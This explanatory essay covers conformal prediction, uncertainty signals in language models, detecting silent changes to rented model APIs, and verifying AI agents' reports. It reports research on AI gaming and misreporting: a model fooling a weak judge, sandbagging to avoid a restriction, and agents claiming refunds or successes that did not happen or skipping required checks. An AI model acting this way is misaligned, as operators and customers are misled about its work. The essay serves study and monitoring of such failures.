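A confidence of 85 percent is only as good as the model's calibration. Conformal prediction avoids this dependence by giving a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it requires no assumptions about the model and few about the data. For a model that suggests diagnoses from X-rays, it could work like this:

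1. The hospital sets aside 999 X-rays with known diagnoses that the model has not learned from.
2. For each one, a program computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. The program sorts the scores and takes the 900th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new X-ray, the program includes every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15 percent.

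If the model gives pneumonia 60 percent, heart failure 30 percent and a tumour 10 percent, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. The hospital could let the system report cases with one diagnosis in the set and send all other cases to a radiologist.

If the new X-ray comes from the same source as the 999 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the lowest 900 is at least 90 percent. This guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model produces large sets, which are of little use. The 90 percent is an average over possible collections of 999 X-rays. For any one collection, the true rate will usually be between 88 and 92 percent.

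The guarantee is an average over all cases, so coverage can be much lower for some groups. Suppose nine tenths of the patients belong to a group for which the sets contain the right diagnosis 95 percent of the time, and for the rest they contain it 45 percent of the time. Overall coverage is still 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90 percent. The hospital can repeat the procedure separately for groups it has identified in advance, if it has enough X-rays from each, but it can't do this for every kind of patient. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that, when the inputs are continuous, no method can guarantee such coverage for each kind of case without further assumptions.

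The guarantee also does not apply specifically to the cases that the system handles alone. Suppose 800 of 1,000 sets contain a single diagnosis, which the system reports automatically, and 100 of those diagnoses are wrong. If the other 200 sets all include the right diagnosis, then 90 percent of all sets do, as promised, but 12.5 percent of the automatic reports are wrong.

### How the guarantee fails under drift

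The counting argument fails without warning when new cases no longer resemble the 999 old ones. Suppose a new infection causes shadows that used to indicate heart failure. The model produces the same probabilities as before and the sets are no larger, but the right diagnosis may now be missing from 25 percent of them. As with other concept drift, the hospital needs labels to detect the change. Once it has them, it can apply the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas to the share of sets that miss the right diagnosis.

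One variant of conformal prediction gives more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new ones. It can handle a change in the mix of patients if the hospital can estimate the change and the relation between X-rays and diagnoses stays the same. The new infection in the example changes that relation.

Another variant, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts the threshold as labels arrive. The program starts with a permitted miss rate of 10 percent. Whenever a set misses the right answer, the program lowers the permitted rate by, say, 0.9 points, which makes later sets larger. Whenever a set contains the right answer, it raises the rate by 0.1 points. Nine hits cancel out one miss, so in the long run about one set in ten misses, however the data change. But with these steps, the average miss rate could still be as much as 9 points off target after 1,000 labelled cases and 0.9 points off after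 10,000. A bank that waits a year for each label would also be adjusting to borrowers from a year earlier.

The adaptive method can also hide the fact that a model is getting worse, because the program enlarges the sets until the hit rate returns to 90 percent. A report that shows only the hit rate will then look normal, so the operator should also record the size of the sets.

### Three signals from language models

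Language models are harder to handle because they write free text rather than assign probabilities to a fixed list of answers. Researchers mostly use three signals instead.

**Token probabilities.** A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. But long answers get low probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, and the model may split probability among several phrasings of the same fact.

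**Agreement among repeated answers.** The operator asks the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates. To calculate one such measure, semantic entropy, a program groups the answers by meaning and computes −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. The result is 0.33 if nine of ten answers agree and 2.3 if all ten differ. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computing as generating one, and the method misses an error that the model repeats every time.

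**Stated confidence.** The operator simply asks the model how likely its answer is to be right.

Studies usually use AUROC to measure how well these signals rank wrong answers above right ones. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) tested Llama-2-13B-Chat, an older open model, on four tasks:

| Signal | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
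| Probability of the whole answer | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Length of the answer | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

On two of the tasks, counting tokens worked better than either signal, probably because a longer answer has more room for a mistake. Semantic entropy was close to chance on two tasks. It did better on one benchmark in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), which tested Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. There it scored 0.77, and stated confidence scored 0.60. On another benchmark, where the model got almost everything wrong, semantic entropy scored 0.54 and stated confidence 0.47, neither clearly different from chance. Operators therefore need to test a signal on their own questions, even if it worked elsewhere.

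The results for larger models are mixed. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured GPT-4o's confidence using token probabilities, with a standard correction for calibration. Across groups of answers with similar confidence, the correlation between confidence and error rate was −0.97. The confidence is therefore informative on average, but it can be much worse at separating individual right and wrong answers than the group correlation suggests.

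Providers often don't disclose token probabilities, so many operators have to rely on the confidence a model states. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested stated confidence in ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 47 to 85 percentage points across the models. Llama-4-Maverick stated an average confidence of 77 percent and had a gap of 79 points. The researchers describe stated confidence as often useful, but operators would need to recalibrate such figures before they could set a sensible threshold.

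### Does scoring teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, explain why language models give confident wrong answers instead of declining.

The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Imagine giving the model a mixture of true statements and random false ones, half of each, and treating a statement as "valid" if the model assigns it a probability above a certain cutoff. The researchers prove that, approximately,

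rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of misclassified statements

provided that the model is well calibrated and there are many more possible errors than valid statements. Grammar follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell good sentences from bad ones. Birthdays follow none. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the researchers expect the pretrained model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors. Kalai and Vempala had proved a simpler version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

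These errors aren't inevitable in a finished product, because later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know". The researchers also argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for declining.

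Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 25 right, while another answers 50, gets 23 right and declines the rest. The first has higher accuracy, 25% to 23%, but makes 75 errors to the second's 27. If each correct answer adds a point and each error subtracts one, the scores are −50 and −4. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report a similar real case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

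The researchers propose stating the penalty in the question itself. If the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds *t*, it should lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. For *t* = 75 percent, the penalty is 3 points, and a model that is exactly 75 percent sure expects 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points from answering, the same as from declining. With these instructions, GPT-5-mini scored higher than o4-mini. The researchers also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree, on four leading models from 2025. It reduced errors in all four but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

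### Replies to the argument

The proof shows that guessing maximises the score, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in today's models comes from such scoring. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it often declines to answer, which is evidence that the incentive isn't decisive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument but adds other causes. Training on human feedback can reward confident answers whether or not they are right, and using language models as graders may do the same. Changing the benchmarks would not remove those incentives. Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, because an error in a biography is harder to score than a wrong date, and a model can express doubt in many other ways.

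Wang and colleagues tested whether current models react when the prompt states a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points per error. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99 percent sure, but the models still answered almost everything. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made practically no difference. An operator therefore can't fix the problem today by adding a warning to the prompt. This doesn't contradict Kalai and colleagues, whose proposal aims to change how developers train models.

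The operator can apply the threshold outside the model instead. When the researchers did this with the stated confidences, all ten models lost fewer points on Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 3 Flash's score at high penalties, scaled to the size of the penalty, improved from −0.52 to −0.17. But the confidences were too inflated for the threshold to work properly, so every score remained below zero, the score a system would get by declining every question.

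GPT-4o seems to behave differently. Its token-based confidence was the best predictor of when it declined, and it had an even chance of declining at 77 percent confidence. The two findings are compatible if a model has a fairly fixed threshold that doesn't change with the stakes. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's internal probabilities may fit its decisions better than its stated confidence.

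Models decline more readily when a question has no answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about invented species of microbes and allowed them to answer "NA". They made up an answer in 33.6 percent of cases, but the rate ranged from 0.5 percent for GPT-5-nano to 92 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. GPT-5-nano was also among the models that kept answering in Wang and colleagues' test, so a model that declines invented names may still guess at hard questions. An operator choosing a model needs to test it on both kinds of question and score the results by how serious an error would be for that operator.

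### Training a model to report its own failures

Another approach lets the model answer as usual and then asks it for a separate report on what went wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After each answer, a further message requests a "confession", in which the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and names any uncertainties. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a task therefore keeps its reward for the task and gets additional reward for reporting the cheating.

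OpenAI tested the model on tasks meant to provoke misbehaviour, such as breaking instructions or exploiting flaws in a test. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to report it in 4.4 percent of all cases. The share of misbehaviour that went unreported depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9 percent if the model misbehaved in half of the cases and 22 percent if it misbehaved in a fifth.

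The model could learn to deceive the second reward model too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually easier, because a model can show how it cheated on a programming task even when it couldn't have solved the task. In one experiment, OpenAI trained a model to write sentences with exact numbers of words, using a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. Yet its confessions became more accurate during training, and it eventually reported nearly all of these failures.

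In a follow-up with a newer training run, Barak and colleagues found that training made the model more likely to report bad behaviour as a breach of its instructions, rather than express uncertainty about whether it had happened. Results worsened on a test of whether a model deliberately does badly to avoid a restriction. In most of the missed cases, the model reported giving wrong answers but not the reason. The researchers also gave confessions to a monitor that normally reads the model's written reasoning. On many data sets, the monitor did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, though on some the confessions helped.

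The main limitation for silent failures is that most unreported failures occurred when the model was confused or hadn't detected its mistake. If it gives a wrong birthday without any internal sign of doubt, it has nothing to report. Barak and colleagues add that a model may report honestly on the questions people ask but not on problems they didn't think to ask about. The experiments were small and used tests designed to provoke failures, so the rates in ordinary use could be quite different. When an agent claims to have cancelled a contract, the supplier's records are better evidence than a second statement from the same model.

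### When the reviewers have too much to do

Critics can object that abstention only moves a failure to a reviewer who has no time to deal with it. The risk-coverage curve can't show whether they are right because it includes only the model's errors. The phone company's staff will also make mistakes, especially since they get the hardest questions, and they may simply accept the chatbot's suggested answer.

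The chatbot would have got 60 of the 200 questions below the 85 percent threshold wrong, so passing them to staff reduces the total number of errors as long as staff get fewer than 60 wrong. If staff are in a hurry and get 15 percent wrong, they make 30 errors, half as many as the chatbot would have made. But if the company raises the threshold to 95 percent, staff receive another 300 questions, of which the chatbot would have got only 30 wrong. At the same 15 percent error rate, staff get 45 of these wrong, and probably more, because they now have two and a half times as much work. The objection is therefore right about high thresholds, but it isn't a reason to reject abstention altogether.

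Drift can overload staff even if nobody changes the threshold. If a new tariff lowers the chatbot's confidence and the number of declined questions doubles to 400 a day, staff who spend three minutes on each will need 20 hours a day, up from 10. The company could instead fix the share of questions passed to staff. That keeps their workload steady, but the chatbot then answers more questions with low confidence, and its error rate rises without anyone noticing. With a fixed threshold, the company sees the growing queue the same day, without waiting for labels.

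When a model declines to answer, someone also needs to review the case promptly. If a hospital's risk model declines to rate a patient at 3 a.m. and no one checks the list of unrated patients until morning, the patient is no safer than if the model had wrongly given a low score.

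## Detecting changes in a model supplied as a service

The phone company in the previous section set its chatbot's confidence threshold for the model it had at the time. If the company rents that model, the provider can change the model overnight, and the threshold may stop working even though the company has changed nothing. The company may not notice, because the product keeps the same name and the chatbot still answers.

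### What can change behind a product name

Companies usually rent a language model through an API, an interface through which their software sends requests and receives answers. They may also buy a finished product built on the model. Either way, the provider can change several things:

| Part | What it is | How a change can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training | New training improves some tasks and worsens others |
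| Number precision | How many bits the computer uses for each number | Fewer bits (quantisation) save money but alter the answers |
| Routing | The choice of server for each request | Some requests reach a server with the wrong settings |
| Sampling code | The program that picks each next word from the model's probabilities | A bug removes the likeliest word |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that go in with every request | An instruction to be brief cuts useful work |
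| Default reasoning effort | How long the model thinks unless the user chooses otherwise | The model makes more mistakes on hard tasks |
| Context handling | How much of the conversation the model receives | The model loses track of what it was doing |

A version number may identify only the weights, so an operator who checks only that number can miss a change in any other row. Anthropic's two postmortems contain examples from most rows, but they are the company's own accounts, and outsiders can't check them against its server logs.

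### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

Users of Claude began to complain about worse answers in early August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three overlapping bugs were responsible:

- From August 5, a routing error sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers raised the share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31.
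- On August 25, a faulty setting on some servers made Claude occasionally insert text that didn't belong, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer.
- In the same week, new sampling code triggered a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The likeliest next word sometimes disappeared from the choice.

The compiler bug became visible after engineers removed a workaround. They had added it in December 2024, when they noticed that the most likely word sometimes vanished at the lowest randomness setting. They removed it in August, after correcting what they believed was the cause, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit calculations. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely words. That method sometimes gave completely wrong results, depending on details such as how many requests a server was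 processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it normally releases changes to a small group first. None of this caught the decline. The company says one reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still reach a right answer.

The complaints were hard to interpret because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, and when complaints jumped on August 29, it didn't immediately connect them with the traffic change. Privacy controls also slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. The corrected routing reached the last platform, Amazon's, on September 18, more than six weeks after the error began.

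Anthropic then added tests for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. It doesn't say how much worse the affected answers were.

### How an average hides a failure

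Suppose the misrouted requests succeeded 40 percent of the time instead of 70. The average success rate then falls by 30 points times the share of affected requests. The table also shows how many tasks a tester would need before and after the change to notice the fall, with 80 percent power and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in either direction:

| Requests tested | Share affected | Fall in the average | Tasks needed each time |
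|---|---|---|---|
| All, in early August | 0.8% | 0.24 points | about 570,000 |
| All, in the worst hour | 16% | 4.8 points | about 1,500 |
| Only those on the wrong servers | 100% | 30 points | about 40 |

No ordinary evaluation could have detected a fall of 0.24 points. A trial release wouldn't have helped much either, because only about eight of every 1,000 trial requests would have been affected. Testing each group of servers separately would have made the failure much easier to find, as with the hospital's small patient groups, and about 40 tasks per group would have been enough. Only the provider could have run that test, because customers can't see which server answers their requests.

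The average also hid how unevenly the bug affected users. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one misrouted message. Routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests probably went there too. One user could therefore get poor responses repeatedly while a colleague noticed nothing. An operator testing a rented model should spread its tests over many sessions and different times of day, because a single session may reach only good servers or only bad ones.

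### Three product changes in 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problem to three changes in the software around the model. These changes also affected two related products.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking made the program appear frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. The company announced the change in a message inside the product, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. Users began to report that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

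On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after a break of more than an hour. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made an edit. The program was supposed to delete old reasoning once, after the break, but a bug made it do so at every later turn, leaving Claude with less and less record of its reasons. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took over a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

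On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in the final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both models tested, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

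Users noticed the problem before Anthropic's tests detected it, as had happened in 2025. The company now wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes outside evidence from Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. Her findings fit Anthropic's explanation, though the postmortem doesn't confirm all of them. InfoQ also quotes a forum user who points out that people notice worse answers in a conversation, while in an automated pipeline the damage may surface only several tasks later.

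According to Anthropic, the API was unaffected throughout. If a company's programmers used Claude Code but its quality team tested the model through the API, the team would have found nothing wrong.

### Telling 70 percent from 67

The 3 percent drop is a realistic example of what an operator may want to detect when it compares two versions. Suppose the old version solves 70 percent of tasks and the new one 67 percent. If each version gets its own random tasks, the number needed per version is

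*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,760

for 80 percent power and a two-sided 5 percent test. Most of this effort goes into cancelling out luck, since one version may happen to get easier tasks than the other.

If both versions do the same tasks, neither can get an easier set. Tasks that both solve or both fail don't reveal which version is better, so only the disagreements matter. Suppose the versions disagree on 10 percent of tasks. For a difference of 3 points, the old version alone must solve 6.5 percent and the new one alone 3.5 percent. The number of tasks is then

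*n* = [1.96 × √0.10 + 0.842 × √(0.10 − 0.03²)]² / 0.03² ≈ 870

With 870 tasks, the operator would expect about 57 disagreements in favour of the old version and 30 in favour of the new one. McNemar's test gives the probability of such a split if the versions were equally good. The more the versions disagree, the more tasks the operator needs. At 20 percent disagreement, the number is about 1,740. At 43 percent, the rate expected if the two versions' results were unrelated, comparing results task by task no longer reduces the number of tasks needed.

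The same version of a language model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The operator should therefore first run the old version twice on the same tasks. If the two runs differ on 8 percent of tasks, most of the 10 percent disagreement between versions is randomness, which repeated runs can average out. Running 350 tasks four times each is then about as informative as running 870 tasks once. This takes more computing (1,400 runs per version instead of 870), but staff write and label far fewer tasks. The operator must average the four runs of each task before comparing versions, because counting them as 1,400 separate tasks would make the result look more certain than it is.

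### Testing whether it is still the same model

An operator who doesn't know the right answers can't compare quality, but can still test whether the model gives the same mix of answers as before. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected about ten replies to each of 25 prompts from an API and from a trusted copy of the model. They compared the two sets using the maximum mean discrepancy, which drift detectors also use for whole records, and treated two replies as similar if they had the same words in the same positions. With about 250 replies per side, the test had a median power of 77 percent against altered models, such as quantised ones. It almost always detected a switch to an unrelated model, but was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions.

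In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 APIs at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven of the APIs produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed measures that alter the output. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, one of Gao's colleagues on the paper, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies. All of Together AI's APIs passed, and the paper states that no provider saw the results before publication. A failed test doesn't prove that a model is worse. On a programming benchmark, the size of the difference in outputs explained only about 39 percent of the variation in accuracy gaps between the APIs and the published weights.

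Hourly checks require a cheaper method. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" and requested one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so they compared averages over several replies. On deliberately altered models, the method distinguished changed from unchanged versions with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.67 for the test by Gao and colleagues. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents instead of $146.

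The researchers then monitored 189 APIs at ten providers, for more than four months in all, and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per API per year. They found none in OpenAI's 19 APIs. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected models with public weights, which a customer might expect to stay exactly as published. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. The researchers therefore couldn't confirm most of the changes, and one was probably a superficial change in how the software turned tokens into text.

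Only 23 percent of the APIs they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. A later method from the same group, by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only text:

1. The operator sets the randomness to its minimum and searches for prompts where two next words are tied for likeliest.
2. An unchanged model keeps giving sometimes one word and sometimes the other.
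3. Even a tiny change in the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same word every time.

The researchers sent five such prompts three times a day. The three replies to an evenly tied prompt will all be the same word on one day in four by chance, so they averaged over the prompts and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. They found eight changes among 53 APIs in 23 days. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which had redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. A customer who kept requesting the same exact version name could therefore have received a new model. The researchers found suitable prompts on only about three quarters of 131 APIs, and for two others they couldn't see the first words the model produced because the provider hid its reasoning.

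### Resellers

Comparison with a trusted copy is most useful when the seller isn't the model's developer. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't offer them. They found 17 such services in 187 research papers and tested three in depth. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 84 percent correctly through the official API and about 37 percent through the shadow APIs. Of 24 endpoints (each a model at one service), 11 failed an identity test. The researchers excluded official cloud platforms, so these figures don't apply to them. They also warn that a service that passes once may switch models later.

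*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that asks a model to choose from a short list, for instance to pick a number at random. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own favourites. The auditor sends five such prompts 50 times each and compares the choices with 5,000 stored replies from a trusted source. The researchers tested 16 current models, substituting each one for every other. For the four claimed models reported in detail, more than 99.5 percent of decisions were correct on average, at a cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit. *KBF* (2026) uses obscure facts instead, including errors that a model repeats consistently.

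### What identity tests miss

Quantisation is often hard to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish text generated by four models from text generated by their 8-bit versions, and the classifiers did no better than chance. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), none of three methods reliably detected the 8-bit versions of two models. Benchmark scores often don't distinguish such versions either. A large Llama model scored 78.2 percent on a general knowledge test at full precision and 77.8 percent at 8 bits, so an operator with similar questions would lose little. But a small Llama model fell from 20 to 15 percent on mathematics problems, and an operator can't know in advance which case applies to its own work.

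A provider can also mix models. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20 percent of a model's replies with replies from its 8-bit version, the test by Gao and colleagues raised an alarm hardly more often than it would by chance. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of requests needed:

*m* = ln(1/*δ*) / (*ε* × *q*)

Here *ε* is the share of requests that go to the substitute, *q* is the chance that a reply from the substitute identifies it, and *δ* is the accepted chance of missing the substitute. If half of the substitute's replies identify it and the operator accepts a 5 percent chance of a miss, the operator needs 6 requests when the substitute answers all of them, 37 when it answers 16 percent and about 750 when it answers 0.8 percent. This is far fewer than the 570,000 tasks in the earlier table, because an identifying reply reveals the substitute,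 while a wrong answer could come from either model. The calculation works only if the real model almost never gives such identifying replies. *SLICE* (2026) also estimates the share of requests that a cheaper model answers, though its experiments used simulated routing.

A dishonest seller can recognise test prompts and send only those to the advertised model. Asking the model for its name doesn't help, because the seller can use the system prompt to give it a different one, and its answers about its own size or precision are rarely reliable.

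Even a correct alarm doesn't show what has changed. Miao and colleagues found that different settings can trigger their test when the model is the same. If a model's weights are secret, the only trusted copy to compare with is the developer's own API. An outsider can use it to catch a dishonest reseller, but can check the API itself only against its earlier replies. If the developer was already serving a faulty version when the operator collected those replies, the test won't detect the fault.

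Trusted hardware could provide stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can certify which program and weights it is running. In a test by Cai and colleagues with a small model, it reduced tokens per second by 15 percent with one request and by 3 percent with 64 simultaneous requests. The provider has to offer this, and the customer has to trust the chip maker. Trusted hardware also wouldn't have prevented Anthropic's bugs, because it would have correctly certified the faulty software the company had installed.

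### A procedure for the operator

The phone company could combine these methods as follows:

1. It requests a fixed ("pinned") version of the model instead of a name that always points to the latest one, and records the version and settings with every answer.
2. It builds a private test set from its own customers' questions and keeps it fixed, so that it can compare versions on the same tasks. Privacy matters because a provider could train on public questions or recognise them. The set should include long conversations and ones that resume after a break, and the tests should go through the same product that customers use.
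3. It runs the current version several times on different days to measure normal variation. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a method for testing rented models, likewise separates differences within one test window from drift between runs.
4. It runs a cheap identity test every day. An alarm leads to a run of the full test set, not to an immediate switch.
5. Before adopting a new version, it compares both versions on the test set and resets the confidence threshold, because a stated 85 percent may mean something different in the new model.
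6. If the new version passes, the company gives it a random 5 percent of questions, then more.
7. It returns to the old version if the results cross a limit that it set beforehand.

The wording of that limit affects how often a worse version passes. Suppose the company tests both versions on 870 tasks and they disagree on 10 percent of them. The measured difference then has a margin of error of about 2.1 percentage points. If the company rejects a new version only when it scores significantly worse, a version that is truly 2 points worse will pass slightly more than half the time. A stricter rule is to accept a new version only if the margin of error rules out a loss of 3 points or more. Under this rule, a version that is truly 3 points worse passes only about 2.5 percent of the time, but the company also rejects one in five versions that are as good as the old one.

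The trial with real customers needs about ten days. Five percent of 1,000 daily questions gives the trial 50 a day, and if the chatbot still answers 80 percent of them, it produces about 400 answers in that time. If staff check them all, the company has just over the 383 cases it needs to notice a rise in errors from 5 to 8 percent.

The company can return to the old version only if the provider still offers it, so the contract should cover this. It could require advance notice before the provider retires or redirects a pinned version, a period when both versions are available, and a changelog that covers precision, system prompts and default settings as well as weights. It could also require the provider to report quality incidents and explain any change the customer detects, which Lambda and Nebius declined to do for the researchers. The notice period has to be long enough for the company's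 tests. If the comparison takes a week and the trial ten days, two weeks' notice would force the company to switch before finishing them.

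## Checking whether an AI agent did what it reports

Suppose the phone company connects its chatbot to the billing system so that the chatbot can issue refunds. The chatbot is now an agent, and the company can't check it by reading its answers alone, because it may tell a customer that it issued a refund when it didn't.

An agent works in a loop, which *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes for agents that use websites. At each step, the model receives the task, the history so far and the current page. It writes a short text and chooses an action, such as clicking a button. Software carries out the action and shows the model the result, and the next step begins. The billing agent does the same with tool calls, such as "look up the bill" or "refund £40". The loop ends when the model writes a closing message or reaches a step limit.

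An agent's closing message is weak evidence of what it did, because the model writes it by producing words that fit the conversation. After a refund request and a few calls to the billing system, "your refund has been processed" fits well whether or not the last call succeeded, and the agent has no step that checks the message against the billing system. Training the model to confess its failures leaves the same weakness, since the same model writes the confession.

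Three kinds of failure need different checks:

- The company can find a false success by comparing the agent's message with the billing system.
- In an invented result, a tool fails or returns incomplete data, and the agent states an answer that the data don't support. If the customer only asked a question, the billing system shows no trace of this.
- In a forbidden shortcut, the agent completes the task but breaks a rule on the way, for instance by skipping an identity check. The refund exists, so a comparison with the billing system finds nothing wrong.

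Shortcuts can distort test scores, but they also matter in ordinary service. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked 265 customer-service runs that a benchmark had counted as successful and found that 21 (8 percent) broke at least one of five rules for using the tools. Advani, whose study of false success follows, cites work by Cao and colleagues that found procedural violations in 27 to 78 percent of reported successes on a related benchmark. The rate presumably depends heavily on which rules the researchers check.

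### How often agents claim false success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured false success on two public benchmarks. In tau2-bench, agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company, and a program compares the final state of the database with the correct one. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight model families. Of these, 1,730 failed, and Advani sorted the failures by searching the closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" or "I'm unable to". Human labels for 200 of these runs matched the sorting 91.5 percent of the time.

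False successes made up 45 to 48 percent of the failures in the airline and shop tasks, but only 3 percent in phone support. They occurred in about 10 percent of all airline and shop runs and 0.4 percent of phone support runs. In phone support, the simulated customer can check the state of the phone, which may discourage false claims. But Advani found only 15 false successes in phone support, and the tasks differ in other ways. The rate varied just as much by model, from 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, the Qwen model tended to infer that an action should have worked, without checking that it had.

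The second benchmark, AppWorld, tests coding agents in simulated apps for email, payments and music. Some of these agents write "success" or "fail" into a database when they finish, so Advani didn't have to interpret their wording. In 75.8 percent of the 1,879 failed runs with such a status, the agent claimed success. This figure covers only two of four agent designs, all running older models such as GPT-4o, and leaves out agents that stopped without reporting anything.

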